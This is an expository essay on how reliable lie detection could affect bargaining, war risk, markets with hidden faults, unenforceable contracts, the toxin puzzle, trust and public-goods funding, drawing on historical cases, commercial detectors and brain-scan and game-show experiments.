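If B thinks A is strong with probability *π*, the low offer is worth 0.8(1 − *π*) + 0.3*π* to B, or 0.8 − 0.5*π*. This is more than the 0.5 B would get by playing safe whenever *π* is below 0.6. At *π* = 0.5, B rationally makes the low offer despite a 50 percent chance of war, because the offer yields 0.55 on average.

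B could ask A whether it is strong, but a weak A would say yes too. In Fearon's model, statements that carry no penalty leave the risk of war unchanged for the same reason. Governments can try to prove their resolve through actions that have a downside for them, such as mobilizing troops or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. But these actions are convincing partly because they raise the risk of war.

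With a perfect detector, B would offer 0.5 to a strong A and 0.2 to a weak one, and there would be no war. B's average share would rise from 0.55 to 0.65.

An imperfect detector has a more complicated effect. Suppose A always claims to be strong, and B sensibly combines the detector's result with what it already believed. The table gives the chance of war for several detectors, including one with the polygraph's median accuracy in the National Research Council's laboratory studies.

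| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance of war if B first thinks A is 50% likely to be strong | Chance of war if B first thinks A is 80% likely to be strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% | 0% |
| Unaided person | 48% | 39% | 50% | 0% |
| Polygraph (laboratory) | 78% | 22% | 11% | 18% |
| Better detector | 90% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When B starts at 50 percent, a person's unaided judgment of whether someone is lying is too weak to change B's offer. A polygraph would prevent most of these wars if it worked as well on heads of government as it does on volunteers in mock crimes, but nobody has shown that it does.

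When B initially thinks A is 80 percent likely to be strong, imperfect detectors cause wars that would not have happened without them. Without a detector, B makes the safe offer of 0.5. With the detector that catches 90 percent of lies, B makes the low offer whenever the detector flags A, because A is then only 31 percent likely to be strong. But the detector also wrongly flags one strong country in ten, and that country fights rather than accept the low offer. B would still use the detector, because its average share rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

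Once B acts on the flags, the chance of war equals the chance that A is strong times the false alarm rate. Catching more bluffs gets B better terms, but war becomes less likely only if there are fewer false alarms.

### Would a test have helped in 1914 or 1904?

Fearon offers two historical cases in which secrecy contributed to war. In one, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." A reliable lie detector might have shown that the Russian minister was serious, if he knew what his own government would do.

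A detector would not help a government that avoids asking a question, as Germany's did in the same crisis. The chancellor did not ask Britain directly whether it would fight, because he wanted to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans. Revealing that support would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

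Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about both armies, but sharing it would have exposed their plans.

In a case like this, a lie detector, unlike an inspection, could show that a state's estimate of its chances was sincere without revealing the plan behind it. A Japanese official could have said "We believe we have an even chance of winning" and passed a test without giving Russia the reasons. The statement would still have been dangerous to make, because Japan's estimate depended on attacking at once, and a worried Russia might have sent reinforcements.

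A detector is also less useful when both sides are sincerely overconfident. If each of the two countries disputing $100 is certain that it would win a war, each expects to get $80 after the costs of fighting, so no split can satisfy both. Both leaders would pass the test because they believe what they are saying. Fully rational leaders would then ask what the other side knew and revise their estimates, but leaders who believed their own propaganda might not.

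### A war that honesty would not prevent

With the same numbers, war can break out even if neither side has secrets. Suppose A is weak this year and everybody knows it will be strong next year. Suppose also that a war would settle who owns the territory for good, and that holding it for one year matters little compared with holding it permanently.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, while A can expect 0.2. Both would be better off if B kept 0.7 and A took 0.3. But next year A could get 0.5 by fighting, so B would have to give A at least 0.5 to avoid a war. That would leave B with at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it can expect from fighting now, so B attacks.

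Even if A's leader passed a perfect lie detector test while promising never to reopen the deal, he or a successor could still reopen it next year. To prevent this war, B would need something that limits what A can do later, such as a slower military buildup or a guarantee from a powerful ally.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one country develops superintelligence, because the others may fear what that country will do afterwards. A lie detector might correct false beliefs about how close each country was to it, but it could also confirm that a decisive shift in power was coming.

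### Does secrecy protect the weak?

One objection to reliable lie detection is that secrecy sometimes keeps the peace and protects weak countries. In the war example, when B thinks A is 80 percent likely to be strong, it offers 0.5 without a test, so even a weak A gets 0.5 and there is no war. A perfect detector would cut the weak country's share to 0.2 without preventing any war. Fearon notes that a state may also hide its military capabilities because revealing them would make it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

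But secrecy protects a weak country only while others think it is probably strong. If B thinks A is 50 percent likely to be strong, it makes the low offer, and a weak A gets 0.2 with or without a detector. Secrecy then doesn't help a weak country, and it exposes a strong one to war. A government could also limit what it reveals by agreeing to answer questions about its resolve but not about its missile sites. The objection therefore applies most to tests that allow unlimited questions, and to testing countries that are already at peace because others overestimate them.

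The reply does not solve another problem in the example, which is that A has little reason to take the test. When the detector prevents a war, B takes the whole benefit, because a strong A gets 0.5 whether it fights or settles.

The two countries could fix this by agreeing beforehand to share the benefit, but only if B could be held to the agreement. Suppose they agree that A will get 0.6 if it proves strong and 0.3 if it proves weak. At *π* = 0.5, A's average share rises from 0.35 to 0.45, while B still averages 0.55. With slightly smaller shares for A, both would gain. But once B learns that A is weak, it can break the agreement and offer only 0.2. A mediator who heard the answer in private and announced only the terms would not solve the problem, because B could infer from a proposed share of 0.3 that A was weak. A piano buyer could ask a court to enforce the agreed price, but A has no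 court that could make B keep the agreement.

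## Would it make promises and contracts easier to trust?

A reliable lie detector would make contracts easier to trust, and it would let people agree on terms that no court can enforce today. A buyer could ask about hidden faults before signing, and a client could ask afterwards whether a contractor did the work. Asking whether the other side intends to keep its word would be the least useful test, because someone can mean a promise when she makes it and still break it next year. For the same reason, the detector would do less for a bare promise than for a contract.

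### Hidden faults and the market for lemons

The piano sale failed because neither person knew the other's limit. A sale can also fail because only the seller knows how good the object is. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this can destroy a whole market.

Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Ideally every car would be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars must have the same price. If that price is $10,000, only people who value their cars at less than $10,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $7,500 to a buyer on average, so nobody will pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the remaining cars are worth only $5,625 to a buyer on average. At any price, the cars on offer are worth an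 average of three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold. Buyers and sellers together lose an average gain of $5,000 a car.

Akerlof therefore concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place. He applies the same reasoning to health insurance. When an insurer raises its premium to cover the bills of older customers, the healthiest of them drop out, and the insurer has to raise the premium again. In a 1956 American survey, 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 percent of people over 65.

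With a perfect detector, buyers could trust what sellers said about their cars, and every car would sell. A much weaker detector might still allow some good cars to sell. Suppose half the cars are good, worth $10,000 to their owners and $12,000 to buyers, and the other half are lemons, worth $5,000 to buyers and a little less to their owners. A random car is worth $8,500 to a buyer, which is too little for the owner of a good car to accept. If all sellers say their cars are good and a buyer relies on his own judgment, a car is worth about $8,800 to him when he believes the seller, which is still too little. With a detector that catches 74 percent of lies and wrongly flags 26 percent of true statements, a car whose seller passes is worth $10,180, so good cars can sell. About a quarter of the good cars would stay unsold because their owners failed the test. The benefit would disappear if sellers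 could retake the test until they passed and show buyers only the last result.

Buyers can already learn about a car's quality by hiring a mechanic or going to a dealer who makes a living by judging cars and guaranteeing them. A lie detector would help most with facts that have left no trace, such as whether the engine has ever cut out on a motorway. It could not reveal a fault the seller doesn't know about. In insurance, it would let healthy people prove they were healthy and pay less, but people who knew they were ill would then face premiums that reflected their higher risk.

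### Terms that no court can check

Suppose a homeowner pays a painter to apply two undercoats. Once the top coat is dry, the homeowner has no cheap way to check whether he did. Economists call such a contract term unverifiable. Sometimes both people know whether one of them broke it, but neither can prove it to a judge.

People leave many terms out of contracts because a court couldn't verify whether they were kept. An employment contract can specify hours but not how hard the employee tries. A client may be unable to prove that a consultant used its secrets to help a rival. Workers face the same problem when a firm promises a bonus for good work, because the manager who would have to pay it has a reason to call the work mediocre. Instead, people rely on reputation and repeat business, or they reward something a court can measure, even if it isn't quite what they want.

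With a lie detector, the painter could agree in the contract to answer the question "Did you apply two undercoats?" when he finishes, and to pay a penalty if the detector flags his answer. In a dispute, the judge would only have to establish the test result. Similarly, the manager could agree to be tested on whether she thought the employee's work was good.

Such questions must be about something the person knows and have a clear yes or no answer. "Did you do your best?" is a poor question because a lazy painter may sincerely think he did. Large companies are also difficult to question because the executive who answers for the company may not know what its workers did.

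### How accurate the detector must be

Write *g* for what the painter gains by cheating, *P* for the penalty, and *h* and *f* for the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. The painter will say that he did the work whether or not it is true. If he is honest, he loses *f* × *P* on average through false alarms. If he cheats, he gains *g* but loses *h* × *P*. Honesty therefore pays when:

**P > g / (h − f)**

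The honest painter must also be willing to take the job, knowing that he may have to pay the penalty anyway. The job has to be worth more to him than *f* × *P*. With the smallest penalty that deters cheating, this means it must be worth more than:

**g × f / (h − f)**

| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Penalty must exceed | Deal must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 48% | 39% | 11.1*g* | 4.3*g* |
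| AI system reading text (average) | 74% | 26% | 2.1*g* | 0.54*g* |
| Polygraph (laboratory) | 78% | 22% | 1.8*g* | 0.39*g* |
| Better detector | 95% | 5% | 1.1*g* | 0.06*g* |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | *g* | 0 |

If skipping an undercoat saves the painter $1,000 and the detector is as accurate as current text-reading AI, the penalty must be about $2,100 to cancel the gain from cheating, and false positives cost an honest painter an average of $540 per job. With the 95 percent detector, the penalty is about $1,100 and the average loss is $56. These figures assume that the detector works as well on people who have had months to prepare their answer as on volunteers in experiments, which nobody has shown.

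If the penalty goes to the homeowner, the honest painter can charge $540 more for the job to cover his expected loss, and she will get that money back on average. But he still bears the risk of an unlucky result, and she profits when he fails, so she should not run the test or word the question. If nobody receives the penalty, as with a ruined reputation, no one else's gain offsets the painter's loss.

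The penalty also can't be more than the cheat can pay. If the painter could never pay more than $1,500, the hit rate would have to exceed the false alarm rate by at least 67 percentage points. The problem is worse in large deals, where an executive might gain millions for a company by cheating but have only a house to lose.

If people can pay large penalties, the best detector for a contract may be one that misses most lies but rarely flags honest people. In the National Research Council's illustration, the same test can be set to catch 80 percent of liars and wrongly flag 16 percent of honest people, or to catch 20 percent of liars and wrongly flag 0.4 percent of honest people. At the first setting, the penalty must be at least 1.6 times the gain from cheating to deter it, and mistaken penalties take an average of a quarter of that gain from honest people. At the second, the penalty must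 be about 5 times the gain, but honest people lose only 2 percent of it on average. The two sides could also save on testing by checking one job in ten at random and making the penalty ten times as large.

The base rate does not appear in these formulas, so the contract can work even if cheating is rare. But if the penalty deters all cheating, every painter who fails the test is honest. A judge who understood this would be reluctant to make him pay, and if painters expected judges to let them off, the penalty would no longer deter them. American and English courts already refuse to enforce some contractual penalties that are out of proportion to the harm. For these contracts to work, courts would have to enforce the penalty against anyone who failed the test, even someone who was probably telling the truth.

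### Can anyone pass a test of intentions?

It would be simpler to ask the painter beforehand whether he intends to apply both undercoats, and hire him only if he passes. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) uses a thought experiment to show what is strange about paying people for their intentions.

A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has it, the money will reach her bank account in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She can then change her mind and keep the money.

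Getting the money is harder than it looks. By the afternoon she will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. She knows this at midnight, so she expects not to drink it, which means she doesn't intend to. She also can't plan to intend to drink and then change her mind after the scan, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging for someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

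Kavka explains the puzzle by arguing that an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. He writes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

If he is right, a person who expects to gain by breaking an agreement can't pass the test just because passing would be profitable. Her partners could therefore learn something useful from a detector and refuse to deal with her. But the detector would not make her more trustworthy. The penalty in the painter's contract does change his behavior, because it comes after the work is due and so gives him a reason to do it.

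Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaced the perfect scanner with one that catches 80 percent of lies (*h*) and wrongly flags 10 percent of true statements (*f*). He put the cost of a day's illness at $100,000. A person who sincerely intends to drink the toxin, says so and then drinks it can expect a net $800,000, while a person who bluffs can expect $200,000. Sincerity is the better option whenever the prize exceeds the cost of the illness divided by (*h* − *f*), the same formula as in the painter's case. But if Kavka is right, rational people can't choose the $800,000 option and can only bluff. Wapner suggests testing this on real people with an existing lie detector, which he believes nobody has done.

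A perfect lie detector could weaken nuclear deterrence. Governments threaten nuclear retaliation to prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened, retaliating may do the victim no good. A leader who understands this might fail a test of whether she would carry out the threat. One fictional remedy is the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which retaliates automatically and so removes the choice.

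### Emotions that make promises believable

Many people keep promises that they would gain by breaking. In his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience can make its owner better off. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even if nobody would find out. She loses some opportunities, but other people will prefer to deal with her if they can tell what she is like. Frank thought they often could, since strong feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake.

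Guilt can also resolve the toxin puzzle. Kavka mentions that promising yourself to drink the toxin could work if you were unusual in taking pride in never breaking a promise to yourself. Such a person has a reason to drink when the afternoon comes, so she can intend to do it.

Frank's theory is weakest in its reliance on a visible sign of honesty. If cheats could easily imitate the sign, honest people would gain nothing from having it. Studies of faces and voices have found very little that separates liars from truth-tellers, though a person's character may be easier to judge than a single statement, particularly for people who know her. A lie detector could replace the sign, because a negotiator could ask, "Would you feel bad about breaking this agreement if nobody found out?"

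### When being trustworthy pays

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) considers how well people would have to read each other for trustworthiness to benefit them. Gauthier was trying to answer a challenge from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whose "Foole" doubts that it is rational to keep an agreement just because it was rational to make it.

Gauthier compares opportunists, who always do whatever benefits them most at the time, with trustworthy people, whom he calls constrained maximizers. Trustworthy people keep agreements with those they expect to keep theirs, and protect themselves from everyone else. If everyone could see which kind everyone else was, being trustworthy would clearly be better, because trustworthy people would cooperate with each other and opportunists would find nobody to exploit. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) points out that this simple argument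 needs people to be transparent, which they are not. Gauthier therefore also considered "translucent" people. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) explains this to mean that each person has a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of person the other is.

To see how good that chance must be, take an agreement that each of two people can keep or break. If both keep it, each gets 2/3, and if both break it, each gets 1/3. If only one breaks it, the one who does gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each is therefore better off breaking it, whatever the other does. Let *r* be the share of trustworthy people in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two trustworthy people recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a trustworthy person misjudges an opportunist and gets exploited. In all other meetings, both people get 1/3. The average results are:

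**trustworthy person: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3**

**opportunist: 1/3 + 2rq/3**

The trustworthy person does better when:

**p/q > 1 + 1/r**

If half the population is trustworthy, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as being exploited. If only a tenth is, it must be more than eleven times as likely. Even if almost everyone is trustworthy, it must be more than twice as likely, because opportunists do well when they have so many people to exploit.

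Now suppose both people take a lie detector test about whether they are trustworthy, and go ahead only if both pass. The ratio *p*/*q* is then (1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*). For unaided judgment it is about 1.2, which is too low for trustworthy people ever to do better than untrustworthy ones. A detector with 74 percent accuracy on both lies and truths gives a ratio of about 2.8, so trustworthy people would do better only if they already made up at least 54 percent of the population. At 95 percent accuracy the ratio is 19, and 6 percent would be enough. If people gradually adopt whatever behavior benefits them most, a modest improvement in detection could turn a suspicious society into a trusting one, though a detector that fell just short of the accuracy needed might change nothing.

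Several philosophers doubt that the argument works even if its assumptions are granted. Mintoff notes that two trustworthy people may both wait forever if each will cooperate only when she expects the other to. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works better for one rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers than for a population in which everybody is choosing what kind of person to be. Both objections matter less if a detector can test people for a fixed habit, such as returning a favor when the other person goes first.

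Trustworthy people can still get unfair terms. Someone known to keep any agreement that leaves her slightly better off will attract partners who offer her very little. Gauthier argues that people should refuse unfair deals. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that each individual gains by accepting them and leaving others to refuse. Koons proposes that people should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, with anyone who deals with such people, and so on. A detector would have to check much more than honesty to make that possible.

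### A sincere intention can change

The main objection to testing intentions is that even a perfect detector shows only what someone intends on the day of the test. The same objection applies to promises between states. Suppose people who sincerely make a promise have a 2 percent chance each month of deciding to break it. After three years, fewer than half would still intend to keep it, and a more accurate test at the start would not change that.

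An opportunist might deliberately become trustworthy to win a partner's cooperation, pass the test honestly, and go back to being an opportunist once the partner has done his share. Gauthier would say that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this argument, along with the suggestion that forming an intention amounts to making a promise to oneself. The risk of such a reversal is greatest with people who can change their character at will. Most people probably can't, and someone who has felt guilty about cheating for forty years is unlikely to stop feeling guilty once she has been paid.

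Repeated tests would help if the other side could still withdraw after a bad result. A lender who pays out a loan in stages could ask before each payment whether the borrower still plans to repay. Asking about facts may also work better than asking about intentions. A buyer could ask a supplier at signing whether he has received a higher offer or is about to run out of money. Both facts are already settled by then, and either is a strong indication of whether he will deliver.

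### What companies already do with lie detectors

Companies already sell lie detection for some of these purposes. Police forces vet recruits with EyeDetect, an eye-tracking test. Its maker, Converus, also advertises customers who have used its technology to prevent losses and enforce company rules in Latin America and to verify documents in Ukraine, according to The Intercept (2023). Counselors in Texas and Florida use it on spouses accused of infidelity. Converus has lobbied American agencies to change federal rules that allow only the polygraph for official tests of this kind.

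EyeDetect relies on the idea that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and that the effort shows in the eyes. The psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept that this is not always so, because most people would find it easier to make up what they did exactly a year ago than to remember it. This is a serious problem for contracts, where an honest contractor might have to think hard to remember a job he finished months earlier.

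Converus says an upgraded version, which also measures signs such as heart rate, is 90 percent accurate. Russ Warner, one of the company's managers, cites a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. That similarity would not show how often the test is right about real lies. In 2020 a member of the company's advisory board said he did not use EyeDetect because the data were limited and came mostly from one laboratory.

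A newer Converus product, VerifEye, runs on a phone. TechBuzz News reports that a test takes about ten minutes, that the customer pays to have it scored, and that the company says it is about 80 percent accurate. The 1988 Act bars most private employers in the United States from using it on staff or applicants.

An employer might find such a test profitable even if most of the people it rejected were honest. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants are hiding a history of theft, and the test correctly identifies 80 percent of liars and 80 percent of truth-tellers. It would flag 4 of the 5 thieves and 19 of the 95 honest applicants, so about 17 percent of its flags would be correct. But among those who passed, the share of thieves would fall from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. An employer with plenty of applicants loses little by turning away 19 honest ones, and those applicants bear nearly all the harm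 from the test's errors. In the painter's contract, though, the honest party can demand a higher price or refuse to sign.

There is little good evidence on whether any of this reduces theft or fraud. The Texas counseling service says in a Converus case study that couples get to the truth more quickly, but it has no independent way of knowing what the truth was. Meijer complained to The Intercept that security agencies buy methods without the kind of trials required in medicine. A retailer could learn more by testing staff at randomly chosen shops and comparing losses there with losses at its other shops. Even a fall in losses would not prove that the test detects lies, since the threat of a test may scare off dishonest applicants, as with the polygraph.

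Published results from lenders and insurers are scarcer still. The closest public example is in England, where The Conversation reported that around 20 local councils were using or planning to use lie detection to find fraudulent benefit claims. Councils face much the same problem as an insurer checking whether a theft happened. If fraud is rare, most of the people they flag will be honest, as with the job applicants. Unlike a job applicant, who can try another employer, an honest claimant who fails the test has nowhere else to apply.

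## Do people cooperate more when they can tell who is honest?

In small experiments, people cooperate more when they expect to be penalized for lying, even if they think the detector is right only about 60 percent of the time. There is less evidence that they cooperate more simply because they can judge one another's honesty. Strangers can predict each other's choices better than chance after a conversation, but contestants on a television game show often share large prizes without any lie detector.

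### Paying for something everyone uses

Suppose five neighbors are deciding whether to hire a security guard for $25. Four of them value the guard at $9 and one at $1, so the guard is worth $37 to the group. They agree to split the bill in proportion to what each says the guard is worth. If everyone is honest, a neighbor who values the guard at $9 pays about $6.10. If she says $1 instead, the reported total is still $29, so they hire the guard and she pays only about 90 cents. But if two of them do this, the reported total falls to $21, which is less than the guard's price, so they don't hire one.

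Economists call this the free-rider problem. It affects anything people can enjoy without paying for it, such as national defense or a cleaner environment. As with the sale of the piano, a theorem shows that no set of rules that relies only on what people say can do all of the following: fund every worthwhile project, make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do, raise the whole cost from the group, and leave every member better off on average.

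*Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich et al., 2009) describes a way around this theorem. The method adds a brain scan, which gives an independent but unreliable estimate of how much each person values the project.

### The brain-scan experiment

Ten people from Caltech each played 50 rounds in an fMRI scanner. In each round, the player learned what a shared project would be worth to them, which was equally likely to be low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10). The player then saw the size of the group, from 5 to 25 people, and the cost, which was always $5 per person, before reporting a high or low value. The project went ahead if the reported values added up to more than the cost.

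Software guessed from the scan whether the player had seen a high or low value. It learned from the same person's other 49 rounds, using the 100 points in the brain that responded most differently to the two kinds of value. This is not quite lie detection, because the scan measured the player's reaction before they reported anything. If the project went ahead, each player's payment depended on both the report and the guess:

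| | Software guesses high | Software guesses low |
|---|---|---|
| Player reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| Player reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

A final adjustment, the same for everyone in the group, made the payments add up to the project's cost.

The players never met. The researchers scanned them one at a time, grouped them afterwards and gave them no results during the game. They told the players that the software had been right 60 percent of the time in an earlier trial, which had involved 14 people. They also showed the players calculations proving that honesty would earn them more.

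Players reported high values truthfully 99.5 percent of the time and low values 96.5 percent of the time. The groups achieved 93 percent of the gain that would have been possible if a planner had known everyone's true value.

Krajbich's team calculated that the best possible rules without a scanner would have achieved only 23 percent. That figure is a theoretical benchmark, not a control group's result. It assumes rules that meet all of the theorem's other conditions, which makes them extremely cautious. Under these rules, a group of five with three high values would fund the project only 19 percent of the time, although it would be worth $29 and cost $25. Groups that ignore some of those conditions can do much better.

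The software was right 56 percent of the time in the main experiment, with a standard error of four points, so it may have been no better than guessing. The players expected it to be right 64 percent of the time. Since they got no feedback, their honesty depended on that belief and on the calculations they had seen. The experiment is better evidence that the payment rules work than that the scanner does.

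### Why a weak signal was enough

Players pay less when the software's guess matches their report. At 60 percent accuracy, an honest player with a high value pays an average of 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 before the final adjustment. If she reports a low value, she pays an average of 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10. A player with a low value pays nothing on average if he is honest and $10 if he lies.

Write *p* for the software's accuracy, and suppose the project will go ahead whatever this player reports. Before the adjustment, lying increases the average payment by:

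**$(65p − 36) for a player with a high value**

**$(65p − 29) for a player with a low value**

Both therefore do better by being honest once accuracy exceeds about 55 percent. With an even weaker signal, the researchers could have raised the amounts at stake, just as the painter's penalty has to rise when the detector is less accurate.

The painter lost money whenever the detector wrongly flagged him. Here, an honest player with a low value receives $20 when the software guesses correctly, which can make up for the $30 he pays when it is wrong. In a group of five honest players, the three with high values pay an average of $7.80 each for a project worth $9 to them, and the two with low values pay an average of $0.80 each for a project worth $1 to them, so all five come out ahead on average.

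A small drop in accuracy changes this. At the 56 percent accuracy the software achieved, an honest player with a low value in the same group would pay an average of $1.64 for a project worth $1 to him. Lying would cost him even more, so his best choice would be to stay out. The experiment didn't test whether players would stay out, because they couldn't opt out of individual rounds.

### Letting people refuse

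Krajbich's doctoral thesis (2011) describes a follow-up experiment, with 50 Caltech students and no scanner, in which players could vote against using the system. A computer program used each student's true value, $1 or $9, to generate a guess that was right 80 percent of the time. Students reported their value honestly in 98 percent of cases when it was $1 and 88 percent when it was $9.

All the students voted for the system when their value was $9, but only 78 percent did when it was $1. An honest student with a $1 value had a one in five chance of paying $14.67 and otherwise received $3.67, before the final adjustment. Krajbich tested whether the students who voted no were those who particularly disliked losses. Seven students disliked losses enough for voting no to make sense, but only two of them did so, which leaves nine of the 11 "no" votes unexplained.

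In another experiment in the thesis, 30 students in groups of five played 20 rounds with a signal and 20 without. Each student had a value from 1 to 20, and the signal was a random number within 10 of that value. The further a student's report was from the signal, the more they paid the rest of the group.

| | Average understatement of value | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Without signals | 5.5 | 88% |
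| With signals | 0.02 | 99.95% |

This is the clearest evidence that an unreliable signal can increase cooperation. It also shows that groups can do fairly well without one, although their results worsened over the rounds. Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017), in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design*, also report that the method works when there are many possible values and when people dislike risk and loss, as most of their participants did.

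### What a real project would need

Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers on the original experiment, suggested in a Caltech announcement that a government could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. Krajbich shows that scanning only some people preserves the incentive to be honest if the payments that depend on the scan rise in proportion. If the government scanned one person in ten, a $30 payment would become $300.

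A bigger problem is teaching the software what a high value looks like. The researchers in the experiment knew the values because they had assigned them, but nobody knows what a highway is really worth to a particular driver. The government might train the software on ordinary goods, because people's purchases show how much they value them. That may not work for everything a government provides. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* found no clear link between what people said environmental projects were worth to them and activity in brain areas associated with value.

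The payment rules do not require brain scans. Krajbich notes that pupil size, or even data on a person's past behavior, could serve as the signal, as long as people don't know what the signal is and can't manipulate it.

### Can people predict who will cooperate?

The economist Robert Frank, who argued that people can often see who is trustworthy, tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) describes the experiment. Ninety-nine participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes and then played the prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing.

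The players knew about the game before they started talking, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The players still predicted each other's choices better than chance.

Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments and found no sign of this ability in the first. They then combined their results with those of the original experiment and two earlier replications. Across all 702 participants and almost 1,400 predictions, people did better than chance.

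This is compatible with people being bad at detecting lies, because the tasks differ. The players talked for 10 to 30 minutes and some already knew each other, while judges in a typical lie detection experiment watch a stranger for about a minute. The players were also predicting what someone would do, not judging whether a statement was false. Two people who get on well may both cooperate and expect the other to cooperate, so their predictions can be right even if neither could spot a liar.

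These experiments don't show that better predictions led to more cooperation. To test that, researchers could let some players choose their partners after talking to them, assign partners to the others at random, and compare how often each group cooperated.

### Promises worth £13,000

Much larger sums were at stake on *Golden Balls*, a British game show broadcast from 2007 to 2009. In the last round, two contestants talked for about 20 seconds and then each secretly chose "split" or "steal." If both chose "split," they shared a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

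When contestants on a game show choose whether to split or steal a prize, stealing never pays less than splitting, whatever the other contestant does. Yet 54 percent of contestants split, according to research by van den Assem and colleagues cited in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025). Women split more often than men, especially young men, and Belot and colleagues found similar patterns in a Dutch version of the show.

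More than half of these strangers cooperated without a detector or an enforceable contract. But if the two contestants' choices were independent, both would share the prize in only about 29 percent of games, one would cheat the other in 50 percent, and both would leave with nothing in 21 percent.

Turmunkh and colleagues found that more than 83 percent of the conversations included a statement about intending to split. Because these statements were so common, their presence alone did little to predict what people would do, but their wording helped. Contestants who misled their opponent in words that they could later defend as true were more likely to steal. For example, a contestant who says she hopes they will both go home happy has not promised to split.

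One explanation is that many people dislike telling an outright lie, even when nobody can punish them for it. If so, promises can carry information, as Charness and Dufwenberg argued in 2006 from their experiments. The models of cheap talk in bargaining leave out this dislike, so they may underestimate how much people can learn from each other without a detector.

A lie detector might do little for the contestants. A woman who learned that her opponent was going to steal would get nothing whatever she chose, and if she learned that he was going to split, she could double her money by stealing. Knowing his plan would lead to more cooperation only if she wanted to return his trust. The detector would be more useful in ordinary business, where she could refuse to deal with someone who planned to cheat her.

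### Do warnings from an algorithm help?

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showed 615 people 20 clips each from contestants' final conversations and offered bonuses for accurately predicting who would steal. The observers were right 53.5 percent of the time, about as often as if they had always answered "split." Some of them learned the right answer after each clip, but their accuracy did not improve. The observers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to how well they did.

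The researchers then trained an algorithm on 302 contestants and tested it on another 128, where it was right 65.6 percent of the time. With so few test cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 74 percent. Besides facial expressions, voice and words, the algorithm used the size of the prize and the contestant's age. Older contestants stole less often, so part of its success came from using age to predict who would steal, rather than from detecting lies.

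In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips, and some of them also saw flags based on the algorithm's most confident predictions. Each person in this group saw two flags that marked a contestant as very likely to steal and two that marked a contestant as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, though the people who saw them did not know this.

| | Correct on clips with a "very likely to steal" flag | Correct on clips with a "very unlikely to steal" flag | Correct on all 20 clips |
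|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | 41% | 63% | 54% |
| Flag shown before the clip | 61% | 67% | 59% |
| Flag shown after the clip | 47% | 63% | 55% |

The flags helped mainly when people saw them before watching the clip. People who had already watched it tended to stick with their own impression. Even the group that saw the flags first judged about 64 percent of flagged clips correctly, while following every flag would have made them right on 75 percent. Some of that group's advantage was probably luck, since they also did three percentage points better on clips without flags.

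An accurate warning would therefore help a negotiator more before a meeting than after it, but a false alarm would also do more harm then, because it could make the negotiator doubt everything the other person said. Some people may not want the advice. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in 2024, only a third of participants paid for an algorithm's prediction of whether a statement was true, though those who did followed it closely.

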